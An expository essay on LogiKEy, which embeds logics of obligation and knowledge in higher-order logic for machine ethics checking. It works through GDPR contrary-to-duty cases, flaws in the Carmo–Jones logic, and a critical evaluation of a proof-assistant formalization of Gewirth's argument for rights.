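LogiKEy, a framework by Benzmüller and colleagues, defines each logic of obligation or belief inside higher-order logic (HOL), so existing HOL provers and model finders can work with it immediately. A designer who dislikes the results can change the logic and keep using the same tools. DCEC, by contrast, is a new calculus for moral reasoning, and its designers had to write a prover for it.

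### A checker for proposed actions

LogiKEy has three layers:

- **Logics.** Definitions of operators such as "ought" and "knows", singly or in combination.
- **Ethical and legal theories.** Axioms that use these operators. Examples are a data-protection law and the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument for rights.
- **Applications.** Machines, such as cars and smart homes, that have to comply with a theory.

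Work on one layer can require changes to the layer below. For instance, if a legal theory turns out to be inconsistent, the problem may be in the logic rather than the law.

In an application, an ethical reasoner uses the theory to check actions proposed by another component, which could be a classical planner or a neural network. Before the machine carries out an action, the reasoner tests it against the theory and returns a verdict with an explanation. The reasoner needs an adequate description of the action, but not of how the other component arrived at it. If a planner proposes to send file 12, and the reasoner's input does not record that the file contains a patient's diagnosis, the reasoner will find no objection.

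### Operators as functions

The simplest way to represent "Carla knows that" in HOL is as a function from truth values to truth values. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) describes a course in which students try this and see it fail. If Carla knows one truth, the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL can prove that she knows every truth, because the function receives the same input, "true", for every true statement.

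The solution is to let formulas stand for functions from worlds to truth values, of type *w* → *o*, and to let operators turn such functions into others. Let Acc *u* *v* mean that world *v* is acceptable from world *u*. The basic definitions are:

- ¬φ is λ*u*. ¬(φ *u*)
- φ ∧ ψ is λ*u*. φ *u* ∧ ψ *u*
- □φ is λ*u*. ∀*v* (Acc *u* *v* → φ *v*)
- ◇φ is λ*u*. ∃*v* (Acc *u* *v* ∧ φ *v*)

The defined symbols belong to the embedded logic, and the symbols in their definitions belong to HOL. □ means "it ought to be that" and ◇ means "it is permissible that". The embedding is shallow because each operator is a HOL function that encodes the operator's truth conditions.

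Suppose the staff ought to ask a patient for consent and wait for her answer. The formula for this unfolds in three steps:

1. □(ask ∧ wait)
2. □(λ*u*. ask *u* ∧ wait *u*). By the definition of ∧.
3. λ*u*. ∀*v* (Acc *u* *v* → (λ*u*. ask *u* ∧ wait *u*) *v*). By the definition of □.
4. λ*u*. ∀*v* (Acc *u* *v* → ask *v* ∧ wait *v*). Applying the inner function to *v*.

Line 4 is true at a world if the staff ask and wait in every world acceptable from it. Isabelle unfolds the definitions in the background, so users can read and write formulas like line 1.

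Quantifiers need only one more definition. If Φ is a function that takes a thing and returns a proposition, then ∀*x* Φ *x* is λ*u*. ∀*x* (Φ *x* *u*). The definition does not fix the type of *x*, so it covers individuals, properties and propositions alike. For example, the statement that Ann ought to keep all her promises can be written □∀*p* (Promised Ann *p* → *p*), which unfolds to

λ*u*. ∀*v* (Acc *u* *v* → ∀*p* (Promised Ann *p* *v* → *p* *v*))

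In every acceptable world, whatever Ann promised there is true there.

A formula φ is globally valid if ∀*u* (φ *u*), and locally valid if it is true at a constant that stands for the actual world. Rules should usually be globally valid, whereas a fact such as a broken promise should hold only locally. Axiom K and the rule of necessitation follow from the definition of □. If the designer also postulates ∀*u* ∃*v* Acc *u* *v*, axiom D follows and the result is standard deontic logic.

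The embedding also provides countermodels, which DCEC does not. If a user conjectures that whatever ought to be the case is the case (□φ → φ), the model finder Nitpick returns a model of a few worlds in which the conjecture is false.

### Unlawfully processed data

Benzmüller and colleagues test their embeddings on a case from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It combines two rules from the regulation with one from a contract:

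- A company ought to process personal data lawfully.
- If it has processed data unlawfully, it ought to erase them.
- If it has processed data lawfully, it ought to keep them, because it agreed with the customer to do so.

The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. Its duty to erase the data is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it takes effect when the company violates its duty to process the data lawfully. The story is consistent, and the erasure rule exists for situations like this.

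Let *L* mean that the company processes Peter's data lawfully and *E* that it erases them. Standard deontic logic produces a contradiction:

1. O*L*. The company ought to process the data lawfully.
2. ¬*L*. It did not.
3. ¬*L* → O*E*. The erasure rule.
4. O*E*. From 2 and 3.
5. O(*L* → ¬*E*). The contract.
6. O¬*E*. From 1 and 5, by axiom K.
7. Contradiction, from 4 and 6, by axiom D.

Isabelle found the contradiction within milliseconds. It could then also prove that somebody ought to kill Mary, a person mentioned nowhere in the rules.

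A natural response is to move the O in one of the conditionals. There are four combinations, and Benzmüller and colleagues have students test all of them on an older puzzle of the same form, in which a man ought to visit his neighbours and to tell them if he is coming. Applied to Peter's data, their results are:

| Contract | Erasure rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(*L* → ¬*E*) | ¬*L* → O*E* | Inconsistent |
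| O(*L* → ¬*E*) | O(¬*L* → *E*) | The erasure rule follows from O*L* |
| *L* → O¬*E* | ¬*L* → O*E* | The contract follows from ¬*L* |
| *L* → O¬*E* | O(¬*L* → *E*) | Both rules are redundant |

A redundant rule adds no requirement. In every acceptable world the company processes the data lawfully, so "if it processes them unlawfully, it erases them" and "if it processes them unlawfully, it sells them" are both vacuously true there. The second and fourth versions therefore give the company no reason to prefer erasing the data to selling them.

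### Ranking the worlds

Standard deontic logic divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable, so it cannot express that some violations are worse than others. The philosopher Lennart Åqvist's system E ranks worlds instead. Let *v* ≥ *z* mean that *v* is at least as good as *z*. The best φ-worlds are those at least as good as every φ-world, and O(ψ/φ), "given φ, it ought to be that ψ", is true if ψ holds in all of them. As a HOL function, it is

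λ*u*. ∀*v* (φ *v* ∧ ∀*z* (φ *z* → *v* ≥ *z*) → ψ *v*)

The rules about Peter's data become O(*L*/⊤), O(*E*/¬*L*) and O(¬*E*/*L*), where ⊤ is a trivial truth, so that the first rule is unconditional. Four worlds, ranked from best to worst, satisfy all three:

| Rank | Processing | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawful | Kept |
| 2 | Lawful | Erased |
| 3 | Unlawful | Erased |
| 4 (actual) | Unlawful | Kept |

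The best world is a lawful one where the company keeps the data. Among the unlawful worlds, the best is the one where the company erases them. This ranking is consistent with the company's violation in the actual world.

Isabelle's tools gave the same result. Nitpick found a model in which the rules and the violation both hold, and a countermodel to the claim that somebody ought to kill Mary. The whole embedding of system E takes about thirty lines.

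However, system E relies on the user to state the right condition. The unconditional statement "The company ought to erase the data" is false in the table, because the company keeps the data in the best world. The condition has to cover everything the company can no longer change, including the violation. A checker that left the violation out would recommend keeping the data.

The ranking can also be incomplete. Suppose a robot can save only one of two patients and the designer has not ranked the two outcomes against each other. Neither outcome is at least as good as the other, so there is no best world. Every statement is then vacuously true in all of the best worlds, and the robot is obliged to do everything. Requiring every pair of worlds to be comparable prevents this if there are finitely many worlds. Benzmüller and colleagues report that this requirement does not change which formulas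 are valid.

### Actual and ideal obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a logic for contrary-to-duty cases that builds the right question into its operators. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, define it in HOL. Instead of a ranking, it has a function ob. A context is a set of worlds *X*, and ob(*X*) contains the propositions that are obligatory in that context. O(ψ/φ) is true if ψ belongs to ob(φ). The function must meet five conditions:

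- **Possibility.** Nothing impossible is obligatory.
- **Locality.** If two propositions are true at the same worlds of a context, then either both are obligatory there or neither is.
- **Conjunction.** If several propositions are obligatory in a context and can all be true together there, their conjunction is obligatory too.
- **Widening.** If *Y* is obligatory in a context *X*, then in any wider context it is obligatory that *Y* holds or *X* does not.
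- **Narrowing.** What is obligatory in a context stays obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible.

Each world *u* also has two sets of alternatives. The actual versions of *u* are those still open, and the potential versions include those that were open in principle. At *u*, *p* is an actual obligation if ob makes *p* obligatory in the context of the actual versions and *p* is false in at least one of them. The definition of an ideal obligation uses the potential versions instead. Because *p* must be false in at least one version, every obligation can be violated, unlike in standard deontic logic.

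In the case of Peter's data, all four worlds in the table are potential versions of the actual world, but only the two unlawful ones are actual versions. The company's ideal obligation is to process the data lawfully, and its actual obligation is to erase them. A lawyer would tell the company the same, and nobody has to add the violation as a condition by hand.

### Kjos-Hanssen's flaw

*First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018), an early report on these embeddings, describes the Carmo–Jones logic as robust in contrary-to-duty scenarios. It does avoid the contradiction, but the mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen found that it produces unwanted obligations after a violation. The proof in Kjos-Hanssen (2020), *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, uses only Locality, Widening and Narrowing. Let *B* be any proposition unrelated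 to *L*, such as that the company pays Mary's rent:

1. *L* is obligatory in the context of all worlds. Premise.
2. *L* is obligatory in the context "*L* or not-*B*". From 1, by Narrowing.
3. "*L* or *B*" is obligatory in the context of all worlds. From 2, by Widening.
4. "*L* or *B*" is obligatory in the context not-*L*. From 3, by Narrowing.
5. *B* is obligatory in the context not-*L*. From 4, by Locality, because "*L* or *B*" and *B* are true at the same worlds once *L* is false.

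The logic therefore implies that a company that has processed data unlawfully ought to pay Mary's rent, and that it ought both to erase the data and to keep them. The logic remains consistent because Conjunction does not combine obligations that cannot be met together, but the obligations it derives after a violation are useless as guidance.

Line 3 is the familiar step from "it ought to be that *p*" to "it ought to be that *p* or *q*", which defenders of standard deontic logic call harmless because the first obligation stays in force. Here the first obligation lapses when *L* becomes impossible, but the second remains in force.

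Kjos-Hanssen argues that Widening and Narrowing reflect different meanings of "obligatory". Widening suits a weak sense, in which whatever holds in all the ideal worlds of a context is obligatory, while Narrowing suits a strong sense, in which only the exact description of those worlds is obligatory. A logic could have a separate operator for each sense.

*Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) shows that a milder problem remains in the revised system Carmo and Jones published in 2022. Suppose a student can get an A, B, C or D. Given A or B, the grade ought to be A, and given C or D, it ought to be C. By Locality, it ought to be "A or C" in both cases. In the revised system, an obligation that holds in two contexts also holds in their union, so the grade ought to be "A or C" given all four. By Narrowing, the same holds given B, C or D,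 and by Locality the grade then ought to be C, even though B is better. Kjos-Hanssen checked the argument in the proof assistant Lean. System E avoids the problem because, with the grades in their usual order, the best of B, C and D is B.

The flaw is relevant to actual projects because the formalization of Gewirth's argument uses an extension of the original Carmo–Jones logic, and embedding a logic in HOL does not remove its flaws.

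### Three wise men

A designer can add belief and knowledge to an embedded logic of obligation by adding more relations between worlds. Each agent becomes a relation *r* of type *w* → *w* → *o*, where *r* *u* *v* means that at *u* the agent cannot rule out *v*. "Agent *r* knows that φ" is λ*u*. ∀*v* (*r* *u* *v* → φ *v*), which is the definition of □ with *r* in place of Acc. For belief, the designer lets agents rule out the world they are in.

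The usual test is the wise men puzzle. A king paints a white or black spot on each of three men's foreheads and tells them at least one spot is white. Each man sees the others' spots but not his own. The king asks each in turn whether he knows his colour. The first two say they do not, and the third then correctly says his is white.

There are eight ways to colour three spots. Every public statement removes the worlds where it is false:

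| Statement | Worlds it removes | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| King: at least one spot is white | All three spots black | 7 |
| First man: I don't know | Only the first spot white | 6 |
| Second man: I don't know | The third spot black | 4 |

If the first man had seen two black spots, he would have known that his own was white. Everyone therefore learns from his answer that the second or third spot is white. If the second man had then seen a black spot on the third, he would have known that his own was white. He did not know either, so the third spot is white in all four remaining worlds, and the third man knows that it is white.

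An ordinary modal operator cannot remove worlds. Benzmüller and Reiche (2021), in *Automating Public Announcement Logic with Relativized Common Knowledge*, therefore give every formula an extra argument *D*, the set of worlds still in play. The two important definitions are:

- "*r* knows that φ" is λ*D*. λ*u*. ∀*v* (*D* *v* ∧ *r* *u* *v* → φ *D* *v*)
- "after the announcement that φ, ψ" is λ*D*. λ*u*. (φ *D* *u* → ψ (λ*v*. *D* *v* ∧ φ *D* *v*) *u*)

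The second definition evaluates ψ in the smaller set of worlds where φ was true.

The puzzle also needs common knowledge, because each man must know that the others heard the king, that they know he heard the king, and so on. A statement is common knowledge if it is true at every world reachable by any chain of the men's relations. First-order logic cannot define this kind of reachability, but HOL can because it allows quantification over relations. We can define *v* as reachable from *u* if every transitive relation that includes the men's relations links *u* to *v*.

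Benzmüller and Reiche first considered defining a formula as valid if it was true at every world when the set *D* of worlds under consideration contained all worlds. Nitpick showed that this definition was wrong by finding a formula that was valid under it but could become false after an announcement. In the final definition, a valid formula must be true for every set *D* and every world in it. With that change, Isabelle automatically proved a version of the puzzle with four wise men.

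Every operator is a function on propositions, so a designer can combine obligation and belief freely. For example, "the nurse believes the robot ought to wake Ann" is written as λ*u*. ∀*v* (Nurse *u* *v* → ∀*z* (Acc *v* *z* → wake *z*)). As in DCEC, the nurse believes everything that follows from her beliefs.

### Intention in the embedded logics

Researchers have formalized intention less carefully than obligation or knowledge. Benzmüller and colleagues list the deontic logics embedded by 2020, and none has an operator for intention. In the formalization of Gewirth's argument, acting for a purpose is a relation between an agent and the purpose, and only the axioms constrain its meaning. A student project embedded a logic of agency with an operator for "sees to it that", but an agent can see to something without intending it.

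Adding intention as one more relation between worlds, as Rao and Georgeff did, would again mean that an agent who intends the patient's recovery must also intend her illness. The function ob suggests a better model. A function could give each agent and world a set of intended propositions, with no conditions on the set, so the set could contain the recovery without the illness. The designer would still have to decide which conditions to add, such as requiring agents to intend the means they have chosen.

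### Faithful embeddings

An embedding is faithful if it proves exactly what the original logic does, and a mistake in a definition could make it prove too much or too little. For system E, faithfulness means that a formula is true in every ranked set of worlds if and only if its translation is valid in all Henkin models of HOL. The proof converts any ranked set of worlds into a Henkin model where the same formulas are true, and any Henkin model into such a ranked set. Benzmüller and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the Carmo–Jones logic, so that embedding also reproduces the flaw Kjos-Hanssen found in the logic.

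These proofs are on paper, and Benzmüller and colleagues point out that they do not guarantee that the code is free of bugs. Checking faithfulness by machine requires representing the formulas of the embedded logic as syntactic objects in HOL. A shallow embedding does not preserve this syntax, so "*p* and *q*" and "*q* and *p*" are the same function.

A deep embedding represents formulas as syntax built from a list of constructors, and a separate function assigns each formula a truth value at each world of each model. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller 2025) presents a deep embedding of propositional modal logic alongside two shallow ones. In the heavier shallow embedding, each formula takes a set of worlds, an accessibility relation, an assignment of truth values and a world as arguments. In the lighter one, it takes only a world, as in the definitions of □ and ◇ above.

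A translation function connects the versions by replacing each constructor with the matching HOL function. Induction on the structure of formulas proves that the translation preserves truth. For example, if φ and its translation agree at every world, then so do □φ and its translation, because each is true at a world exactly when the formula under the box is true at all accessible worlds. Isabelle carried out these inductions automatically.

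The light shallow embedding is also the easiest to reason with. Isabelle's provers proved 36 of 38 valid test statements in it, compared with 34 in the heavy shallow embedding and 33 in the deep embedding. A designer can therefore use the light embedding for everyday reasoning and the deep one to check that the light one is correct.

Quantifiers make faithfulness harder to prove. In *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL*, the light embedding has one variable for each natural number, so its variables can name only countably many individuals, but a model may have more. The paper solves this with a machine-checked version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which shows that every such model contains a countable part where the same formulas are true.

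Only HOL itself remains to be trusted. In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) give a deep embedding of its core in Isabelle/HOL, with machine-checked proofs that its rules are consistent and derive exactly what holds in all Henkin models. The consistency proof needs only a model with a single individual. Proving consistency with an added axiom that there are infinitely many individuals would require a stronger theory, but LogiKEy's embeddings do not assume that axiom.

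### Undecidability

The standard objection to this approach is that HOL is undecidable, so a prover may never return a result to a robot that is about to give an injection.

Benzmüller and colleagues reply that simple modal formulas unfold into the guarded fragment, which is decidable. For example, the formula about asking and waiting becomes ∀*u* ∀*v* (Acc *u* *v* → ask *v* ∧ wait *v*), in which Acc guards the quantifiers. The obligation operator of system E does not have this form, because it compares each world with every other φ-world. But if its conditions and contents are propositional, its definition needs only two variables for worlds, and first-order logic with two variables is also decidable. The data-protection rules quantify over data and people, but the example has only two of each, so a program could write out every instance.

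A general-purpose prover can fail even on a decidable problem. When Benzmüller and colleagues tested whether the data-protection rules in system E were contradictory, the provers ran out of time, as they normally do when there is no proof to find. The model finder Nitpick found a model, which showed that the rules were consistent. Running a prover together with a model finder therefore answers many questions that one of them alone would leave open.

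This fails if a logic has only infinite models, since Nitpick searches for finite ones. The student who embedded the logic of agency ran into this problem. The problem matters for moral agents because that logic also represents time, and a robot's duties often depend on what it does next.

A designer can make the checker safe against time-outs by allowing an action only if the prover shows within a fixed time that the action is permissible. The robot will then sometimes refuse permissible actions. Refusing is acceptable when the task is sending a file, which can wait, but not when a patient has stopped breathing. For emergencies, the designer would have to prove the relevant permissions in advance and store them.

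## Gewirth's argument for rights, checked by a proof assistant

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive human rights from the fact that people act for purposes. His conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, is that every agent ought to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as its own. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018) encodes the argument in Isabelle/HOL, using an embedding of the Carmo–Jones logic of obligation. Isabelle verified the proof, but the axioms also imply statements that Gewirth would have rejected.

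### From purposes to rights

The encoding follows a summary by Deryck Beyleveld, who has defended the argument for decades. An agent reasons about itself:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose *E*.
2. *E* is good, in the sense that I value it enough to pursue it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a claim right to them.
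6. So every purposive agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

A claim right is a right that puts other people under a duty. In *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, Beyleveld counts life, health, food, shelter, mental equilibrium and accurate information among the things every agent needs.

Line 2 requires only that *E* be good for the agent, as a burglar's purpose is good for the burglar. Gewirth does not argue that *E* is really good. Each line is supposed to be dialectically necessary, Gewirth's term for something I must accept if I understand what it is to be an agent. The step from line 4 to line 5 is the most disputed.

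### What "I" contributes

When Ann and Ruth each say "I have a right to freedom", the same sentence expresses two different propositions. The philosopher David Kaplan explained this by treating a sentence's meaning as a function from contexts to propositions, where a context has a speaker, a place, a time and a world. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller keep only the speaker, whom they call the agent, and the world. If *c* is the type of contexts, a sentence's meaning has type *c* → *w* → *o*, which they abbreviate as *m*.

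Kaplan calls a sentence indexically valid if it is true in every context, at the world of that context. The standard example is "I am here now". Whoever says it is right, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Indexical validity is therefore weaker than truth at all worlds, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use it to model what any agent must accept. They also add an operator for it:

□ᴰφ is λ*c*. λ*w*. ∀*d* (φ *d* (World *d*))

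This can be read as "it is a priori that φ". Neither *c* nor *w* appears after the lambdas, so □ᴰφ is true at every world or at none.

### The axioms

Purposes have type *m*, the type of sentence meanings, so "Ann acts on the purpose that Ruth recover" relates Ann to a sentence meaning, just as "Ann believes that Ruth will recover" does. "Good" also relates an individual to a sentence meaning. A property is a function from individuals to sentence meanings. Freedom and well-being together form one property, FWB. "Needs" relates an individual, a property and a purpose. A purposive agent, or PPA, is anyone who acts on some purpose.

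The axioms hold for all values of their variables:

| Axiom | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | PPA *a* → □ᴰ PPA *a* | Whoever is an agent is one from every perspective |
| Goodness 1 | ActsOnPurpose *a* *P* → Good *a* *P* | What *a* pursues is good for *a* |
| Goodness 2 | Good *a* *P* ∧ Needs *a* *M* *P* → Good *a* (*M* *a*) | If *P* is good for *a*, so is having what *a* needs for it |
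| Goodness 3 | ◇ₚφ → O(φ/□ᴰ Good *a* φ) | If φ is possible then, given that it is a priori good for *a*, it ought to be that φ |
| Need | Needs *a* FWB *P* | Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose |
| Possibility | ◇ₚ FWB *a* | Anyone might have them |
| Contingency | ◇ₚ ¬FWB *a* | Anyone might lack them |
| Ought to can | Oᵢφ → Oᵢ◇ₐφ | If it ought to be that φ, it ought to be that φ can happen |
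| Interference | (∃*b* Interferes *b* φ) ↔ ¬◇ₐφ | Somebody interferes with φ exactly when φ cannot happen |

◇ₚ means "in some potential version of this world" and ◇ₐ means "in some version that is still open". Oᵢ is the Carmo–Jones operator for ideal obligation, which applies only to things that can fail. The last definition is of a claim right:

RightTo *a* *M* is Oᵢ ∀*b* ¬Interferes *b* (*M* *a*)

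Ann has a claim right to a property if it ought to be that nobody interferes with her having it.

Gewirth stated the first two goodness axioms himself. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, count the third goodness axiom, the interference axiom, and "ought implies ought to can" as premises that the formalization revealed. Kant's law, that whatever ought to be is possible, is already a theorem of the Carmo–Jones logic. The proof needs the stronger "ought implies ought to can", which says that someone who ought to do something ought to be free to do it. This principle is also closer to Gewirth's text.

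### Variables for purposes and properties

Six of the nine axioms contain a variable for purposes or other contents, and so does the definition of an agent. Goodness 2 also has a variable for properties, *M*. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller claim in *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations* that modelling such a theory adequately requires truly higher-order encodings.

That is too strong, because the usual translation of HOL into first-order logic also works here, with contexts, worlds, contents and properties treated as sorts of individual. The designer would have to add a comprehension axiom for each complex content in the proof, such as "nobody interferes with Ann's freedom and well-being". In HOL the designer doesn't have to add these axioms, which is useful in a theory that covers any purpose whatsoever.

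### A proof in under a second

Here is the proof for Ann, in an arbitrary context:

1. ActsOnPurpose Ann *E*. Assumption.
2. Good Ann *E*. From 1, by Goodness 1.
3. Needs Ann FWB *P*, for every *P*. By the need axiom.
4. □ᴰ Good Ann (FWB Ann). Her freedom and well-being are a priori good for her.
5. O(FWB Ann/□ᴰ Good Ann (FWB Ann)). By Goodness 3 and the possibility axiom.
6. Oᵢ(FWB Ann). From 4 and 5, since she might have freedom and well-being and might lack them.
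7. Oᵢ◇ₐ(FWB Ann). From 6, by "ought to can".
8. Oᵢ ∀*b* ¬Interferes *b* (FWB Ann). From 7, by the interference axiom.
9. RightTo Ann FWB. From 8, by definition.

The argument doesn't depend on who Ann is, so the result covers every purposive agent. The 2018 version proved only that each context's own agent has the right. In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the stronger theorem that every purposive agent has the right from every perspective.

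An ordinary laptop checks the whole proof in under a second, and Isabelle's automatic tools can find each step. Nitpick found a model of the axioms with one context, one individual and two worlds, so the axioms are consistent. The model needs two worlds because the individual must be able both to have and to lack freedom and well-being.

### Everything possible is good

Goodness 3 is the axiom that leads from value to obligation. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as the weakest implicit premise they could find, because it applies only to what is good a priori. In fact it is extremely strong. Let φ be the content that Ann lacks freedom and well-being:

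1. ◇ₚφ. By the contingency axiom.
2. O(φ/□ᴰ Good Ann φ). From 1, by Goodness 3.
3. □ᴰ Good Ann φ is true at some world. From 2, because in the Carmo–Jones logic nothing is obligatory given an impossible condition.
4. □ᴰ Good Ann φ is true at every world. From 3, because a formula that starts with □ᴰ is true everywhere or nowhere.
5. Oᵢφ. From 2 and 4, since φ can both hold and fail.

So it is good for Ann to lack freedom and well-being, and it ought to be that she lacks them. The theory also proves that she ought to have them, and the Carmo–Jones logic allows such conflicts.

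The same reasoning works for any content that could hold but could also fail to hold. Suppose that Ann might or might not poison Ruth. Then it ought to be that she does, and by the last two axioms she has a claim right to poison Ruth. Bernard Williams had raised a milder version of this worry about an argument he modelled on Gewirth's. He thought that if my need for freedom gave me a right to it, then wanting anything else should give me a right to that too.

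The published proof relies on this consequence. Line 4 requires some purpose to be good for Ann in every context. The proof derives this from Goodness 3, the possibility axiom and the rule about impossible conditions, not from the fact that Ann acts. It doesn't use lines 1 and 2 to derive her right. The axioms therefore give every individual a right to freedom and well-being, whether or not it ever acts.

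A consistency check cannot detect this problem, since the axioms are consistent. A test like the one about killing Mary, which Benzmüller and colleagues ran on the data-protection rules, would have exposed the problem with Goodness 3. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked that the logic alone does not make every truth obligatory, but the published file has no such test after the ethical axioms.

There is a simple repair, which is to assert the obligation only when the condition is true:

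◇ₚφ ∧ □ᴰ Good *a* φ → O(φ/□ᴰ Good *a* φ)

The argument then works as Gewirth intended. Ann acts on some purpose, so by the agency axiom she acts on some purpose in every context. In each context some purpose is good for her and she needs freedom and well-being for it, so these are a priori good for her. Lines 5 to 9 follow as before. The unwanted results no longer follow, because the repaired axioms have a two-world model in which Ann ought to have freedom and well-being and it is false that she ought to lack them.

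Even after the repair, the axiom assumes that what is necessarily good for someone ought to be. Kai Nielsen accused Gewirth of inferring a normative "ought" from a non-normative "must". Beyleveld, in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, rejects the charge by appealing to the principle of hypothetical imperatives. By this principle, if Ann needs *X* to achieve *E*, she ought to pursue *X* or give up *E*. Anyone who denied this would not understand what it is to pursue a purpose. Because Ann needs freedom and well-being for every purpose, she can escape the "ought" only by accepting damage to her ability to act.

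This is a good reply, but it only supports an "ought" about what Ann should do for the sake of her own purposes. The conclusion of Goodness 3 is that something ought to be the case, without specifying who ought to bring it about.

### Whose obligation?

In the comments on their proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller explain line 5 as "I ought to pursue my FWB" and line 6 as an "other-directed" obligation. Gewirth's critics dispute this change, but the formulas don't express it because the obligation operators have no place for an agent. A formula can therefore be read first as Ann's advice to herself and later as a duty for everybody else.

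If the operator instead had an index, so that Oₐφ meant "*a* ought to see to it that φ", the steps from line 6 to line 8 would show that Ann ought to see to it that nobody interferes with her, for example by locking her door. It would not follow that Ruth ought to leave Ann alone. A designer who wanted that conclusion would have to add an axiom for it.

Williams's main objection is that my need for freedom gives me a reason to oppose interference with my freedom but not with yours. Christine Korsgaard similarly argued that consistency can require me to admit that your desires are reasons for you, but does not require me to share those reasons.

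Beyleveld agrees that the objection defeats the argument Williams constructed, but denies that this is Gewirth's argument. In his version, Albert must accept that he ought to defend his freedom and well-being. He cannot keep them if Brenda takes them away, so he must also accept that she ought not to take them against his will. Albert must then hold that he has this right simply because he is an agent. If he claimed it because he was clever, he would imply that he would lack it if he were not clever, which contradicts what he must accept merely as an agent. Since Brenda is also an agent, Albert must accept that she has the same right.

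Williams accepts the final step, that if agency alone grounds my right, it must also ground yours. The weak point is the earlier move from "I ought to resist Brenda's interference" to "Brenda ought not to interfere". A chess player who wants to win ought to resist attacks on her king, but she need not think her opponent ought to refrain from attacking. Gewirthians can answer that a chess player is free to stop playing, whereas nobody can stop being an agent and still have purposes. That makes the "ought" inescapable for the agent, but it does not explain why it should bind anyone else.

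Beyleveld has since offered another argument for the step. If Agnes decided to be impartial and treated Brian's necessary commitments as she treats her own, she would have to protect his freedom and well-being, which amounts to granting him a right. Beyleveld argues that impartiality could not have this effect unless Agnes's commitment to her own freedom already amounted to claiming a right. A critic can reply that impartiality itself produces the right, by turning a commitment that guided only Brian into one that guides Agnes too.

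The encoding cannot help settle this dispute because it leaves out the distinction the dispute depends on, between what is necessary for one agent and what is necessary for another. Beyleveld writes {φ} with a subscript to show for whom φ is necessary, so what Albert must accept and what Brenda must accept are separate claims. The encoding's operator □ᴰ has no subscript. Kaplan's contexts could supply one if the designer defined "necessary for *a*" as truth in every context whose agent is *a*, but the function that picks out a context's agent appears in none of the nine axioms. Each axiom already holds for all individuals from every perspective, so the step from "I" to "everyone" is trivial.

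### Interference by nobody

Under the interference axiom, if somebody successfully interferes with φ, then φ cannot happen, and if φ cannot happen, then somebody interferes with it. The second conditional implies that if an earthquake leaves Ann with no chance of well-being, somebody has interfered with her. It also implies that somebody is interfering with the existence of round squares, because they cannot exist.

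The proof needs the second half because an ideal obligation requires a potential world where it is violated. For "it ought to be that nobody interferes with Ann" to hold, there must be a potential world where somebody does interfere with her. "Ought to can" supplies a world where she cannot have freedom and well-being, and the second half implies that someone interferes with her there. With only the first half, the axioms allow a model in which nobody ever interferes with anything, and so nobody has any claim rights.

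The argument could instead use a much more modest premise, that for each person there is a potential world where somebody interferes with that person's freedom and well-being. With this premise and the first half, line 8 follows from line 7, because the Carmo–Jones logic allows an obligation to be weakened. Kjos-Hanssen's proof against that logic uses the same kind of weakening, so a designer who fixed the flaw it exposes would have to recheck this step.

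Fuenmayor and Benzmüller make the interference axiom true at all worlds, not just indexically valid. They report that their tools could neither prove nor refute the theorem with the weaker version. A model with two worlds refutes the theorem under that version. Let Ann have freedom and well-being in the actual world and lack them in the other, and let nobody interfere with them in either world. The weaker axiom constrains only the actual world, where Ann has no lack to explain. "Nobody interferes" is true in both worlds, so it cannot fail, and Ann therefore has no right.

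The definition of a right also differs from Gewirth's because it forbids interference by every individual *b*, including Ann herself. Nitpick's model contains only one individual, so the only duty in it is that individual's duty to itself. Beyleveld holds that under Gewirth's principle agents have no duties to themselves and can release others from the duties owed to them. For example, Ann can agree to an anaesthetic that takes away her freedom for an hour. The formula doesn't include consent, so it would count the anaesthetist as violating her right. Adding "*b* is not *a*" and "against *a*'s will" would bring the formula closer to the theory.

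### Binding an artificial agent

AI researchers' interest in Gewirth comes largely from *Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai 2014), which proposed using his principle to restrain advanced AI. No machine, however intelligent, can square the circle with ruler and compass, and Kornai wanted to bind machines to an ethical principle in the same way, with a theorem that holds whatever they value. Gewirth's argument would apply to any artificial general intelligence, because such a system would act for purposes and be able to reason. Kornai called for a formal proof to replace the philosophical debate.

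The analogy is weak because the theorem about the circle shows that nobody can square it, while a theorem about rights shows at most that an agent who violates them is inconsistent. Kornai concedes that people live with contradictions all the time, as when somebody eats cheesecake knowing they should not. As a remedy, Kornai proposes that more rational machines would restrain the others, and hopes to support this with a further theorem that no deductive system can prove more than its rivals unless it also proves Gewirth's principle. Such a theorem seems unlikely, because a system with no word for "ought" could prove every known theorem of mathematics without proving the principle.

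Kornai also wanted a derivation with no axioms beyond logic, since a machine can reject any others. The encoding has nine such axioms. A machine could reject one of them, Goodness 3, without contradicting itself, because the other eight have a model in which Goodness 3 is false.

A machine may also fail to recognise people as agents. The encoding includes a proof that whoever is an agent from their own perspective is an agent from everyone's, but this follows directly from the agency axiom and does not help a robot work out whether a particular patient has purposes. Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson argue that agents should, as a precaution, treat whatever behaves like an agent as one. Kornai suggests a similar rule but does not know how to prove that a rational machine must adopt it.

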